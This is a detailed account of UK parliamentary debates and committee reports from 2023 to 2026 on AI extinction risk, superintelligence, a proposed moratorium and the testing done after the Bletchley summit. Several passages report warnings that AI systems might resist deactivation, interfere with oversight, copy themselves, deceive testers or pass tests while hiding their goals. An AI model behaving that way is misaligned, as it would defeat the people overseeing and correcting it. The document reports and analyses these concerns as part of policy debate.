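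Nobody ridiculed the idea of extinction, but peers did joke about chatbots taking their jobs. Viscount Colville, a television producer, read out a paragraph ChatGPT had written for him about journalism, then promised the rest of his speech was his own. Devon said he should probably have asked AI to write all his speeches that day.

Lord Londesborough had tested two chatbots and found their speeches credible but generic. He wondered whether "Peerbots" with more knowledge and lower running costs might one day replace members. His serious point was that as many as five million British workers might face the same prospect within ten years. The Press Association's report, which LBC published as *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with ‘higher productivity’* (2023), led with the joke.

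### What the front benches said

Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, said that Sunak "seems to oscillate between various narratives". He said the government had published a White Paper with an almost entirely voluntary approach, and that shortly afterwards the Prime Minister was talking about AI as an existential risk. Since March, Downing Street's language about danger had grown stronger while its policy stayed the same, so he was right about the mismatch, but "oscillate" wrongly suggests that the government was going back and forth. Clement-Jones gave no opinion on whether the risk was real, but he asked whether the government should regulate before artificial general intelligence arrived.

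Bassam also said that the Prime Minister had changed tack, and asked, "Where will he end up?" He thought ministers had been slow to recognise the dangers and wanted them to adopt the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for inaction. Applied to superintelligence, that principle could justify a ban, but Bassam did not call for one. Labour's one firm promise was to criminalise the deliberate training of chatbots to promote terrorism and violence.

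Viscount Camrose, replying for the government, gave "the possibility of super-intelligence putting humanity in danger" as an example of a risk that was hard to measure. He later said the White Paper's central functions would let ministers identify, monitor and respond to risks, "including existential risks, as raised by my noble friend Lord Fairfax".

Monitoring had been the policy since March, but Camrose's description of the risk had changed. In his April answer to Lord Birt, he had put existential risks among those of "low probability". In July he called the pioneers' warnings "stark", adding "however uncertain they may be". This wording was firmer than his April answer but less alarming than his unscripted remark in June that Lord Reid's scenario would "become reality" if countries ignored the risks.

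Camrose did not say what ministers would do if their monitoring found a problem. He described the White Paper as a first step and said the government was "unafraid" to go further, but he did not commit it to a bill. He gave a more definite answer to peers who asked about copyright, which existing law already covered. He said that copying works to extract data infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception allows it.

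Ravensdale closed by telling the House that his eight-year-old son had suggested people just stop inventing AI. Ravensdale himself hoped for an AI bill in the King's Speech that autumn.

### Fairfax returns, January 2026

By January 2026 Labour was in government and Camrose spoke for the opposition. On 8 January Fairfax opened a short debate in Grand Committee, where peers debate outside the main chamber and do not vote. He had support from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and he cited a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human control.

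Parallel Parliament records that Fairfax now wanted the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be five years left to act, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared there were fewer.

Some peers did not accept his account. Baroness Bennett, a Green, said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI, and spoke instead about power cuts and flood warnings. Kidron, who had helped propose the debate, argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems for which nobody was responsible and in which nobody could intervene in time, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Her worry was similar to Rees's about dependence, though she put more blame on American suppliers.

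### Could a moratorium work?

Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked ministers whether they planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hunt said companies were racing because each feared its competitors, and pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would favour a pause if everyone else joined. He recalled that countries had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally difficult times.

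The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope". Foster and the Bishop of Hereford also wanted a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would stand in the way.

Most opponents of a moratorium agreed that there was a danger. Tarassenko said general AI carried real risks but that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general AI. The consultation would weigh whether to legally require companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which at the time could test them only by voluntary agreement. Patel, another of the crossbenchers behind the 2023 debate, shared the fear of uncontrollable weapons and also thought moratoriums would not work. Only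 Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, objected on principle, saying that inquiry and discovery were part of human nature and that nobody should suppress them.

Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, gave the fullest objection. He said North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and huge installations. He argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would leave the West worse off than North Korea or al-Qaeda.

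Markham's doubt about enforcement applies to the international moratorium Hunt had asked for as well as to a one-sided one. His claim about hiding is weaker, because the most advanced AI, as Goldsmith had explained on 8 January, depends on chips made with scarce lithography machines and installed in massive data centres, which inspectors could find. A terrorist group could not assemble that equipment unnoticed. Markham's argument would be stronger if researchers learned to train such systems with much less hardware. A moratorium on research would also be harder to check than one on large data centres.

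Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent and said that every country had signed it within two years, but the last countries did not join until 2009. The two cases also differ because manufacturers could switch to substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a company that wants superintelligence has no equivalent substitute.

### Who had moved

Among those who spoke in both 2023 and 2026, Clement-Jones changed his position the most. In 2023 he gave no view on extinction. By January 2026 he had signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. He told the House that regulating how people use AI would fail once a system was more intelligent than its regulator.

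Camrose also changed his position. As a minister he had defended a framework with no new legislation, but ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, now lists him as a supporter, alongside Browne and Kidron. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* shows that he had joined by December 2025. He was in opposition by then, and it is easier to call for regulation than to introduce it in government. In the 8 January debate he spoke about "dangers" but did not mention extinction. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Hunt raised superintelligence at question time on 26 January, Camrose said any regulation of its development would have to be global.

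Browne had become one of the campaign's leaders, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. St John's views had changed less. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that he asked on 26 January what risks superintelligence posed to the economy and the labour market. He now treated superintelligence as something ministers should plan for, but did not ask whether it might kill anyone.

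These cases are weak evidence about the House as a whole. Only three of the 13 speakers on 8 January had spoken in July 2023, and only one of the 11 on 29 January. Stowell, Rees and Giddens took no part in either January debate. Peers who go to a debate about superintelligence are also more likely to worry about it than those who go to one about advanced AI in general.

Campaigners had also changed. In 2023 Browne said that peers had all received briefings that raised concerns about how police and welfare officials were already using AI. In January 2026 Fairfax, Hunt, Foster and Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, all acknowledged help from ControlAI. The group had been briefing British lawmakers about the risk of extinction since November 2024, and says it has briefed more than 150. Cass told the committee she could drop some of her quotations because others had already used them. Peers who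 repeat the same quotation from a chief executive may have the same briefing, so their speeches can't be assumed to be separate judgements of the evidence.

The peers may still have been sincere, since they receive briefings from many groups and ignore most of them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes only about five to ten supporters to emails from ControlAI's subscribers and suggests that direct briefings recruited most of the rest. By July 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Berger was leading the campaign, and more than 125 lawmakers backed it (Fortune, 2026).

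### What Labour ministers answered

Ministers' views had changed much less than those of the peers questioning them. In a written answer of 17 December 2025, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". On 8 January Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts thought general AI could arrive by 2030. He said the MI5 warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating AI only where people use it let developers escape regulation. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

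Lloyd answered Hunt on 29 January. She said the AI Security Institute was tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control. She would not speculate about legislation and did not say directly whether the government would seek a moratorium. She argued that being a global leader in developing and deploying AI would "keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took this as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal.

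Foster had asked Lloyd to formally acknowledge extinction risk as a national security priority. Lloyd did not, and neither she nor Leong used the words "extinction" or "existential" in the January debates. Camrose had told the Lords in 2023 that the government would monitor existential risks. His Labour successors had a working institute and could say much more about how ministers were studying loss of control, but they said less than he had about its possible consequences.

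## The Commons committee's report and the government's reply

The Commons committee finished its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 19 July 2023, five days before the Lords debate, and published it on 31 August. The committee had received more than 100 written submissions and questioned 24 witnesses. The report opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, acknowledged this in the next paragraph, and concluded that AI was "not yet a perfect substitute for the way things are done now".

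They then listed twelve challenges that any system for governing AI would have to meet:

| Order | Challenge | The committee's concern | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable | 3 |
| 2 | Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want | 6 |
| 3 | Misrepresentation | AI can fake a person's behaviour, opinions or character | 3 |
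| 4 | Access to data | Few organisations hold the datasets that the most powerful AI needs | 2 |
| 5 | Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | 2 |
| 6 | Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | 4 |
| 7 | Open source | Open code may help innovation, but closed code may make harms easier to regulate | 3 |
| 8 | Copyright | Some models use other people's work | 4 |
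| 9 | Liability | Developers may or may not be responsible when others do harm with their AI | 3 |
| 10 | Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | 3 |
| 11 | International coordination | AI is global, so its regulation must be too | 4 |
| 12 | Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life | 6 |

Existential risk came last in the committee's list, but that did not necessarily make it the least important. Clark told the Press Association that no one risk was a priority and that they "all have to be addressed together", according to LBC's *Government urged to address AI ‘risks’ to avoid ‘spooking’ public*. The passage on existential risk is also one of the longest, at more than twice the length of the one on bias and slightly longer than the one on copyright, and only privacy has as many paragraphs. But two of its six paragraphs are about weapons and defence, and the MPs committed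 themselves to less here than on bias or copyright.

### The existential passage

The members wrote in their own voice that the risks of bias "are clear". On copyright, they wrote that policy must establish the rights of people whose work AI uses, and that "these rights must be enforced". They introduced only the twelfth challenge as somebody else's opinion, beginning with "Some people think" and adding that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security".

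This condition is easy to meet, because the threat only has to be possible. The remedy is stranger, because national security agencies protect a country from hostile states, terrorists and spies. That would help if somebody used AI to make a pathogen, but much less if an American company lost control of its own model, which is closer to what Cohen had warned the committee about in January.

The committee cited four people who took the threat seriously. One was Ian Hogarth, an investor, who had written in the Financial Times in April that "God-like AI" could bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Two months later ministers made him chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, an appointment the committee welcomed. Osborne thought such predictions could come true and suggested the control of nuclear weapons as a model for preventing that. The committee also cited Cohen's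 example of a button on Mars.

The fourth was Clifford, whose warning about catastrophe the committee mistakenly presented as support for a warning about extinction. It wrote that he expected "such a prospect", meaning the one Hogarth had described, to be realistic soon, but then quoted him as saying that AI could "kill many humans, not all humans". Clifford had been talking about biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

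The paragraphs on security draw on the submission by Jess Whittlestone and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange, and on Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser. In June, Sedwill had told a Lords committee on AI weapons that he did not expect AI to affect military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had. His view of military doctrine has little bearing on whether an AI could escape control.

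For the other side, the committee quoted Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, and Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review. Neither was a witness, and both quotations came from the magazine's newsletters. Pineau complained that concentrating on AGI "takes the oxygen out of the room". That is a complaint about how people divide their attention, and she could be right even if the danger were real. Heaven suggested that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". He gave a reason to be suspicious but didn't identify a faulty step in anyone's argument.

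The committee had heard better objections. Osborne had explained in January why skill at games is weak evidence of skill in the real world. Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had made a similar point about the NHS, where data are messy and circumstances change unpredictably. The committee quoted her in an earlier chapter on what AI could do, but did not connect her point to extinction.

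The passage also left out Cohen's reasoning, so readers would learn that he compared AI to a deadly button but not why he thought an AI would kill anyone. It omitted the dog, the bear and the treat cupboard, as well as his proposal to forbid certain designs and Fletcher's questions to the technology companies.

The committee drew no conclusion about whether the threat was real. It asked the government to address all twelve challenges "through domestic policy and international engagement". It made no separate recommendation about extinction, and the chapter contains none for any other challenge.

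Members came closer to giving an opinion in their chapter on the technology. They wrote that AI should not be seen as "something that creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", and compared it to other technologies, in which people give a tool instructions and use what it produces. This reasonably described how most people used ChatGPT that summer. But it is hard to reconcile with the twelfth challenge, because a machine that cannot make independent decisions can threaten human life only if a person misuses it or relies on it too much.

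Cohen's argument required only a system that plans and tries to secure its reward, not a sentient one. The remark about self-improvement was also soon out of date, given what AlphaEvolve had done in Google's data centres by 2025.

The members rejected the spring's best-known proposal, a pause in developing some kinds of AI, because they were "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". This objection is about feasibility, so someone who feared extinction could share it. They added that it would be irresponsible to ignore AI leaders who called for regulation, but that companies in a strong position sometimes use regulation to keep out newcomers. They wanted the government to "accelerate, not to pause" its own work on rules.

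### A bill for other reasons

The committee's main recommendation was that the government include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would set out its legislation for the coming session. In the White Paper, ministers had said they expected eventually to require regulators to have "due regard" to five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. The committee thought this commitment was enough to justify a bill.

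The committee gave two reasons for legislating quickly. The coming session would be the last before a general election, and the committee thought a new government was unlikely to get a law through before late 2025. In the meantime, the European Union's AI Act might become the standard that companies followed everywhere, which would be hard to displace. At one point the committee mistakenly asked whether ministers would legislate in the next "Parliament", which strictly meant after the election and so would have allowed the delay it wanted to avoid.

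The committee did not cite extinction risk in its reasoning for the bill, and the bill would have done little to reduce that risk. Its due-regard duty would have applied to regulators such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, which oversee the use of AI in particular industries, but no British regulator was responsible for what a company trained in its own data centre. The committee allowed for the bill to include "any further requirements that may emerge", but suggested none for superintelligence.

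The committee also asked ministers to check whether regulators needed new powers, and wanted the summit to base its discussions on the twelve challenges. That would have put copyright and bias on the agenda of a meeting that ministers had called to discuss the most serious risks from frontier AI.

### The press moves the twelfth challenge

The committee's own publicity gave extinction little prominence. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, the existential challenge appears only in the list of challenges, where it comes last. Clark's accompanying statement was about rights "ranging from personal privacy to national security" and the need to legislate faster.

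The committee asked ministers to deal with the existential threat along with eleven others, without singling it out, but some outlets gave it more prominence. Cozier (2023) put it in her headline, *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*. TechRound reprinted the list with "Existential threat" at number one, and told its readers that MPs wanted the threat to humanity to be a focus of any government.

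Only some of the coverage exaggerated the prominence of extinction in the committee's report. The Independent kept the committee's order, and PoliticsHome concentrated on the call for legislation. PoliticsHome also softened the threat to human life by describing it as one "in the long-run", a qualification that is absent from the committee's wording.

Clark told The Independent that day that if AI can develop new medicines, "it also has the ability to develop toxins", but he did not say how many people a toxin might kill. His reasoning was much like that in Clifford's warning about weapons, which Clark had seemed to discount in June.

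### The government replies

Ministers took eleven weeks to respond. The UK Parliament published their reply on 16 November, after the King's Speech, which had not included an AI bill.

Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, a law firm's summary, describes how ministers dealt with each subject:

- On the twelve challenges, they agreed with the committee, and so accepted the existential one at least as something governance should address.
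- On action so far, they pointed to the Bletchley summit and its declaration, a paper on safety processes for frontier AI companies, the Taskforce and the new AI Safety Institute.
- On monitoring, they had set up a central function in government to watch for existing and emerging AI risks.
- On legislation, they did not want to rush, and preferred to learn first about what models could do and what risks they posed.

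The measures in the government's reply suited the existential challenge better than most of the others the committee had raised. They included a central risk function, which the White Paper had said would monitor existential risk, and the AI Safety Institute, which was meant to examine the most capable models. Ministers gave the same list for bias, liability and copyright, saying that foundation models caused or worsened many of these problems. A safety summit seems unlikely to help a musician who objects to a company training AI on her songs. Even for extinction risk, ministers offered research and monitoring but no way to stop a company from building a dangerous system.

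Ministers declined to legislate. In a passage the committee later quoted, they said that "rather than rushing to legislate" they wanted to learn about capabilities and risks while considering "the frameworks for action". They promised to respond to the White Paper consultation by the end of 2023 but did not do so until February 2024.

Before the government replied, Clark called the absence of an AI bill "disappointing" in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). He gave the same reasons as in August, that regulators needed up-to-date powers and that by 2025 it might be too late for the British approach to become the international standard. He did not mention extinction, although Sunak had told the public less than two weeks earlier that humanity might lose control of AI.

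Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records that on 9 November Clark congratulated Donelan in the Commons on getting the United States, the European Union and China to agree a communiqué, and asked her to think again about a bill. Donelan told MPs that the government would "absolutely" legislate in future, according to the Inverness Courier's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. She preferred a global agreement for now because the government could not wait a year for a law to pass.

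That was a good argument for making a voluntary agreement quickly, but a weak one against starting on a law as well, since the year would begin only when ministers introduced a bill. Her other argument, that a hasty law might be a bad one, was stronger, and Clark had made it himself in June. But he was now asking for a duty that ministers had proposed in March and had had months to consider.

The committee wrote to Donelan the next day about AI governance. Parliament published the letter on 16 November, two hours after the government's reply. Donelan's answer to Clark is dated 24 November, and the committee released it on 6 December.

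Ministers used stronger language about the danger than the committee did. The committee attributed the claim of a threat to "some people", whereas Sunak had himself said that losing control of AI was possible, though unlikely. But the committee thought a bill was urgent, and ministers thought it was premature. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's November notice, *Prime Minister’s representative to AI Summit questioned on UK approach* (2023), contrasted the summit's concern about "potentially existential threats" with the committee's own list, which it said dealt with the effects of AI "right now". This was not quite accurate, because the twelfth item on the list was the existential challenge.

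### The final report, May 2024

The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, days after Sunak called a general election. By then it had questioned 33 witnesses and visited Washington, Boston and Brussels. Aaron Bell, who had questioned Cohen the longest, was no longer a member. In the report, the committee went back through the twelve challenges in the same order and proposed a response to each.

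The committee rewrote its summary of the existential challenge. It had previously attributed the idea to "some people", but now gave its own opinion that the risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", though policy should focus mainly on "the here and now".

The committee's evidence had changed too. In this passage it used work by the government and by researchers preparing for the summits, and did not mention Cohen, Osborne, Hogarth, Clifford or the two sceptics from the newsletters. The AI Safety Institute had said it would test whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful models. A government discussion paper for Bletchley had described two ways of losing control. People might hand over more and more decisions until they could not easily take them back, or AI systems might try to gain influence and reduce human control.

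The committee also quoted an expert paper for the May 2024 summit in Seoul, which warned that AI agents might gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid "being deactivated" because doing so helped them achieve their goals. This is the main reason for thinking that an AI might resist people. It is very close to the argument that Cohen had first given the committee sixteen months earlier, using his examples of a dog and a bear, but the committee did not credit him. The warning is also relevant to Metcalfe's question about pulling the plug, and the committee mentioned that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a treaty requiring developers to build in an off-switch.

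The committee then concluded that the government's original assessment, "high impact but low probability", "appears to be accurate". This does not follow from the evidence it had just set out. The Seoul paper had found no expert consensus on the likelihood of the worst outcomes, including humanity losing control of AI. That disagreement is a reason to call the probability unknown rather than low. The committee may have had good grounds for its judgement, but it did not give them.

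The committee said regulators should concentrate on AI's present effects, while the national security agencies, with help from the AI Safety Institute, should assess and respond to existential risk. If the danger grew, it said, governments should discuss what to do at international meetings such as the summits.

The question of who was responsible, which the interim report had left open, now had an answer. But much of what the security agencies do is secret, so MPs would find it harder to follow their work on extinction than a regulator's work on bias. The institute also depended on companies for access to their models. The committee was concerned by reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, and asked ministers to name any developer that had refused. The committee also described a global governance regime as neither realistic nor desirable, so if the danger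 did grow, countries would be meeting at summits with no power to enforce decisions.

The committee's summary called the black box challenge perhaps the most far-reaching of all. The members accepted that nobody might ever fully explain how some models work, and told regulators to concentrate on testing what the models produce. Cohen had also expected inspection to fail, but he doubted that tests would help much either and wanted to prohibit dangerous designs instead. Testing is a sensible way to check a medical tool for errors, but the committee didn't explain how it would work on a system whose goals would be served by passing the tests.

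### From "should" to "stand ready"

In 2023 the committee said there should be an AI bill in the next session, but in 2024 it recommended only that the next government "stand ready" to legislate if existing laws, regulators and voluntary promises proved insufficient. There was no time left for a bill before the election, and Donelan had told the committee in December 2023 that "every Government will have to legislate eventually" but that hers would not do so yet.

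The law under discussion had also changed to one covering the most capable general-purpose models. In its February 2024 response to the White Paper consultation, the government said it would legislate if it decided that existing measures were inadequate, that companies might not all keep their voluntary promises, and that current legal powers could not deal with the risks. The committee asked how ministers would decide whether these conditions had been met, including whether they would look at a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also wanted a quarterly review.

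Rules based on those measures could apply to a company before anyone used its model, which the due-regard duty could not. They would address concerns about loss of control much better than the 2023 bill, although the committee did not recommend them for that reason. The committee left the decision to the next government.

### Labour's answer, January 2025

Labour won the election in July 2024, and Parliament published the new government's response on 10 January 2025. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary, though the committee had asked them only to be ready to legislate. Ministers promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

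Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* notes that the rules would cover only a few organisations and that ministers also intended to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* says the purpose of legislating was to ensure the safety of AI. Safety covers much more than preventing extinction, so this does not show that ministers accepted Cohen's argument. But they had promised to regulate the developers who might build a superintelligence, which neither the White Paper nor the committee's proposed bill would have done.

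A year after the promise, Baroness Lloyd still would not speculate about legislation. In the Commons in May 2026, Kanishka Narayan listed what the government was doing to make AI development responsible: building expertise in the institute, encouraging companies that check AI systems, and "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use". Sunak's ministers had chosen that approach to regulation in March 2023. According to Westminster Brief, the next questioner cited warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats.

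## The Bletchley summit before the Commons, November and December 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Sunak had told the public a week earlier that humanity might lose control of AI, so members no longer had to persuade ministers that extreme risk deserved attention and could ask how likely ministers thought it was and what they planned to do about it.

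### A King's Speech without an AI bill

The King's Speech of 7 November included no general bill on AI. A week later, the Labour peer Lord Griffiths pointed out in a debate that the Speech had given AI safety one sentence, which promised that Britain would "continue to lead international discussions" (Hansard, *House of Lords*, 2023).

Hansard (2023) lists clean energy as the theme of the 9 November Commons debate on the King's Speech. Earlier that day, MPs complained about the missing AI bill when the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, made a statement about the summit. By then the Commons committee had already questioned two of the summit's organisers.

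### Clifford and Mian, 8 November

Matt Clifford had been Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian was a director general in the technology department. Six of the eight MPs present had questioned Cohen or Osborne in January. None of the 103 numbered questions in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript is about extinction, and no MP asked Clifford how likely any catastrophe was.

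Clifford said GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that models with 10 to 100 times as much investment would appear in 2024. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He also mentioned the "more catastrophic risks" of putting ever more of society under the control of AI. Mian said the summit had discussed how far AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them. No MP followed up on either remark.

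In June Clifford had told a television presenter that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not zero". In November he gave no figure for that chance, but he called the risk of people using existing models for cyber-attacks or biological attacks "relatively low".

Stephen Metcalfe came closest to the subject of catastrophic risk when he asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford replied that it hardly mattered, because someone killed by a robot would not care whether it was conscious. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in an uncertain environment, and said AI systems were starting to have it. He did not expect human-level AI in the next year or two, but said some very intelligent people in the field thought it "totally possible" within the decade. He did not say what such a system might do to people.

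Greg Clark, the chair, was more interested in whether the summit's idea of safety covered existing harms. Clifford said it did, and that bias was a safety risk. At the summit, the new AI Safety Institute had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. He rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected very powerful models within a year. But he admitted that countries still disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue.

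Clark used Clifford's answer against the government, asking where its instructions to regulators were if bias was a safety risk. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, had said that the US safety institute would issue technical guidance to regulators. Britain's standard for public bodies to disclose how their algorithms work was voluntary, and Clark said it had produced only six reports in over a year.

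Mian answered that the department had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission could act against deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people). Mian did not know, and said the department was still considering the question for its response to the White Paper, although ministers had already decided against a bill.

In January, a question from Tracey Crouch had prompted Cohen to say that AI could kill everyone. She now told Mian that she found some of the witnesses' evidence "quite frightening" and that he had not reassured her. But she proposed the committee's narrow bill for existing regulators, which would have done little about the danger Cohen described. Katherine Fletcher, who had asked technology companies in February how to turn off a dangerous AI, was worried in November that safety rules might crush small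 businesses. Clifford thought the burden should fall on the few companies that build the most powerful models, since a small firm could not afford to train one.

### What the companies had agreed to

The summit's main practical result was an agreement that governments would test new models for extreme risks before release. Nine companies signed up, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Clifford said governments should be involved because companies do not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and because competition would push companies to cut testing short. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no serious rival at the time.

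The testers would use each model in the form the public would get. They would test a chatbot by chatting with it, but would need the full model if the company planned to let anyone download and alter it. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model could help a terrorist. It addresses Cohen's worry less well, because he expected a dangerous system to behave well until it was strong enough not to have to. Testing just before release is also too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still using it privately.

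Aaron Bell asked why China had not joined the testing agreement. Clifford said Chinese companies did not serve Western customers, and that Britain had never planned to discuss such intrusive tests with a country it did not co-operate with on security. Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, and whether AI companies had promised full access to their models. Clifford said that the declaration created no formal obligations, and that the companies had promised access for the tests in good faith but could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

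### Donelan's statement, 9 November

Donelan was more explicit than Clifford about the danger. Hansard records her telling the Commons that the government could not dismiss the "countless experts" who warned of "risks of humans losing control". Twelve MPs then questioned her. The table shows how many raised each subject, with MPs who raised more than one counted under each.

| Subject | MPs | Who |
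|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | 0 | |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 2 | Rodda, Doughty |
| Legislation or regulation | 6 | Rodda, Clark, Stone, Evans, Doughty, Brock |
| People left out of the summit | 3 | Thomson, Brennan, Brock |
| Jobs | 1 | Blackman |
| Elections | 0 | |
| Bias | 0 | |
| China | 0 | |
| Only other subjects | 3 | Fletcher (cyber-security), Everitt (Milton Keynes), Hanvey (medical testing) |

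Nobody asked about loss of control, although Donelan had just raised it. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, was the only questioner to use the word "existential", and he was talking about the survival of the creative industries. His Labour colleague Stephen Doughty came closest to describing a catastrophe. He asked whether the government was urgently assessing how hostile states were using AI for military purposes, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Donelan said AI could amplify existing dangers.

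None of the MPs asked about bias or elections either, so they were not simply choosing present harms over future ones. Half of them asked about legislation or regulation. Clark wanted ministers to deal with "here-and-now risks" as well as frontier AI. He and Luke Evans, another Conservative, pointed out that companies and public bodies were already using the technology. Jamie Stone, a Liberal Democrat, asked for cross-party talks so that policy would survive a change of government, and Donelan agreed to hold them.

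### Labour and the SNP

Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, read out the part of Sunak's October speech about chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, but stopped just before the sentence about humanity losing control. He called what he had read "stark warnings" and said it was confusing for the public to hear them from a Prime Minister who was in no rush to regulate.

He then asked how ministers would compel a new company to join the voluntary scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped co-operating. Both questions applied whether the danger was a terrorist or an AI that nobody could control. Donelan called the testing agreement "monumental" but answered neither question. Clifford had in effect answered the second the day before, when he said companies could walk away.

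Labour wanted binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, citing the danger of misuse. On 14 November Baroness Jones told the Lords that a Labour government would introduce them "urgently", because unchecked models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. In May 2026, with Labour in office, there was still no AI bill, and a Liberal Democrat peer called its absence "all the more inexplicable" (Church in Parliament, *King's Speech Debate*, 2026).

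The Scottish National Party (SNP) focused on who had attended the Bletchley summit. Richard Thomson thought the declaration was a useful starting point but objected that ministers had excluded the devolved governments. Deidre Brock made the same complaint and accused the government of falling behind the European Union on regulation. Donelan replied that AI was not a devolved matter. Neither SNP MP said which dangers regulation should cover.

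### Peers debate the Speech

The Lords debated the King's Speech over five days, according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates King's Speech* (2023). Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2023) reproduces the Bishop of Oxford's speech of 13 November, in which he described climate change and AI as "areas of existential risk". He did not mention extinction, so he may have meant only that both were very dangerous. He asked ministers to involve trade unions, academics and faith groups in their talks with technology companies.

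The next day Labour's Lord Bassam asked Viscount Camrose, the junior technology minister, whether Britain would follow the United States in regulating AI. Eight other peers asked follow-up questions, none of them about extinction. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Camrose was embarrassed that the government seemed to give pedicabs a higher priority. Camrose said he was not, and quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who had compared regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925.

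The comparison doesn't help Camrose much, because Parliament had passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920. He was also selective in quoting LeCun, who thinks fears of human extinction are misplaced. Minutes earlier Camrose had cited Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and would lead the summit's international report on the science. Camrose had told peers in June that "the risk is there", but in November he quoted one of the best-known sceptics of that risk to explain why there was no bill.

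In the debate on the King's Speech, Baroness Kidron made the fullest objection to talk of extinction. She thought that calling AI an existential threat produced "fabulous headlines" but left everyone outside the industry feeling powerless. She argued that because people build, sell and use AI, they can still decide who benefits and who gets hurt. Her examples of present harm included child abuse images, copied books and faked voices. She concluded that the threat to humanity was "tech exceptionalism", the idea that technology companies need not follow ordinary rules, rather than the technology itself.

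Kidron was right that a warning can make people feel helpless, but that doesn't affect whether the warning is true. Such warnings had not made the government helpless, since ministers had responded by setting up an institute to test models. She also said that humanity had a record of containing inventions that could annihilate it, which is a reason to try to contain dangerous AI too.

Lord Willetts, a Conservative former science minister, thought new technologies did not always need new laws. He said it was already a crime to try to make a biological weapon, with or without AI. This is true, but a prosecution after a pandemic would not undo the harm, and the criminal law can't deter an AI that has escaped human control.

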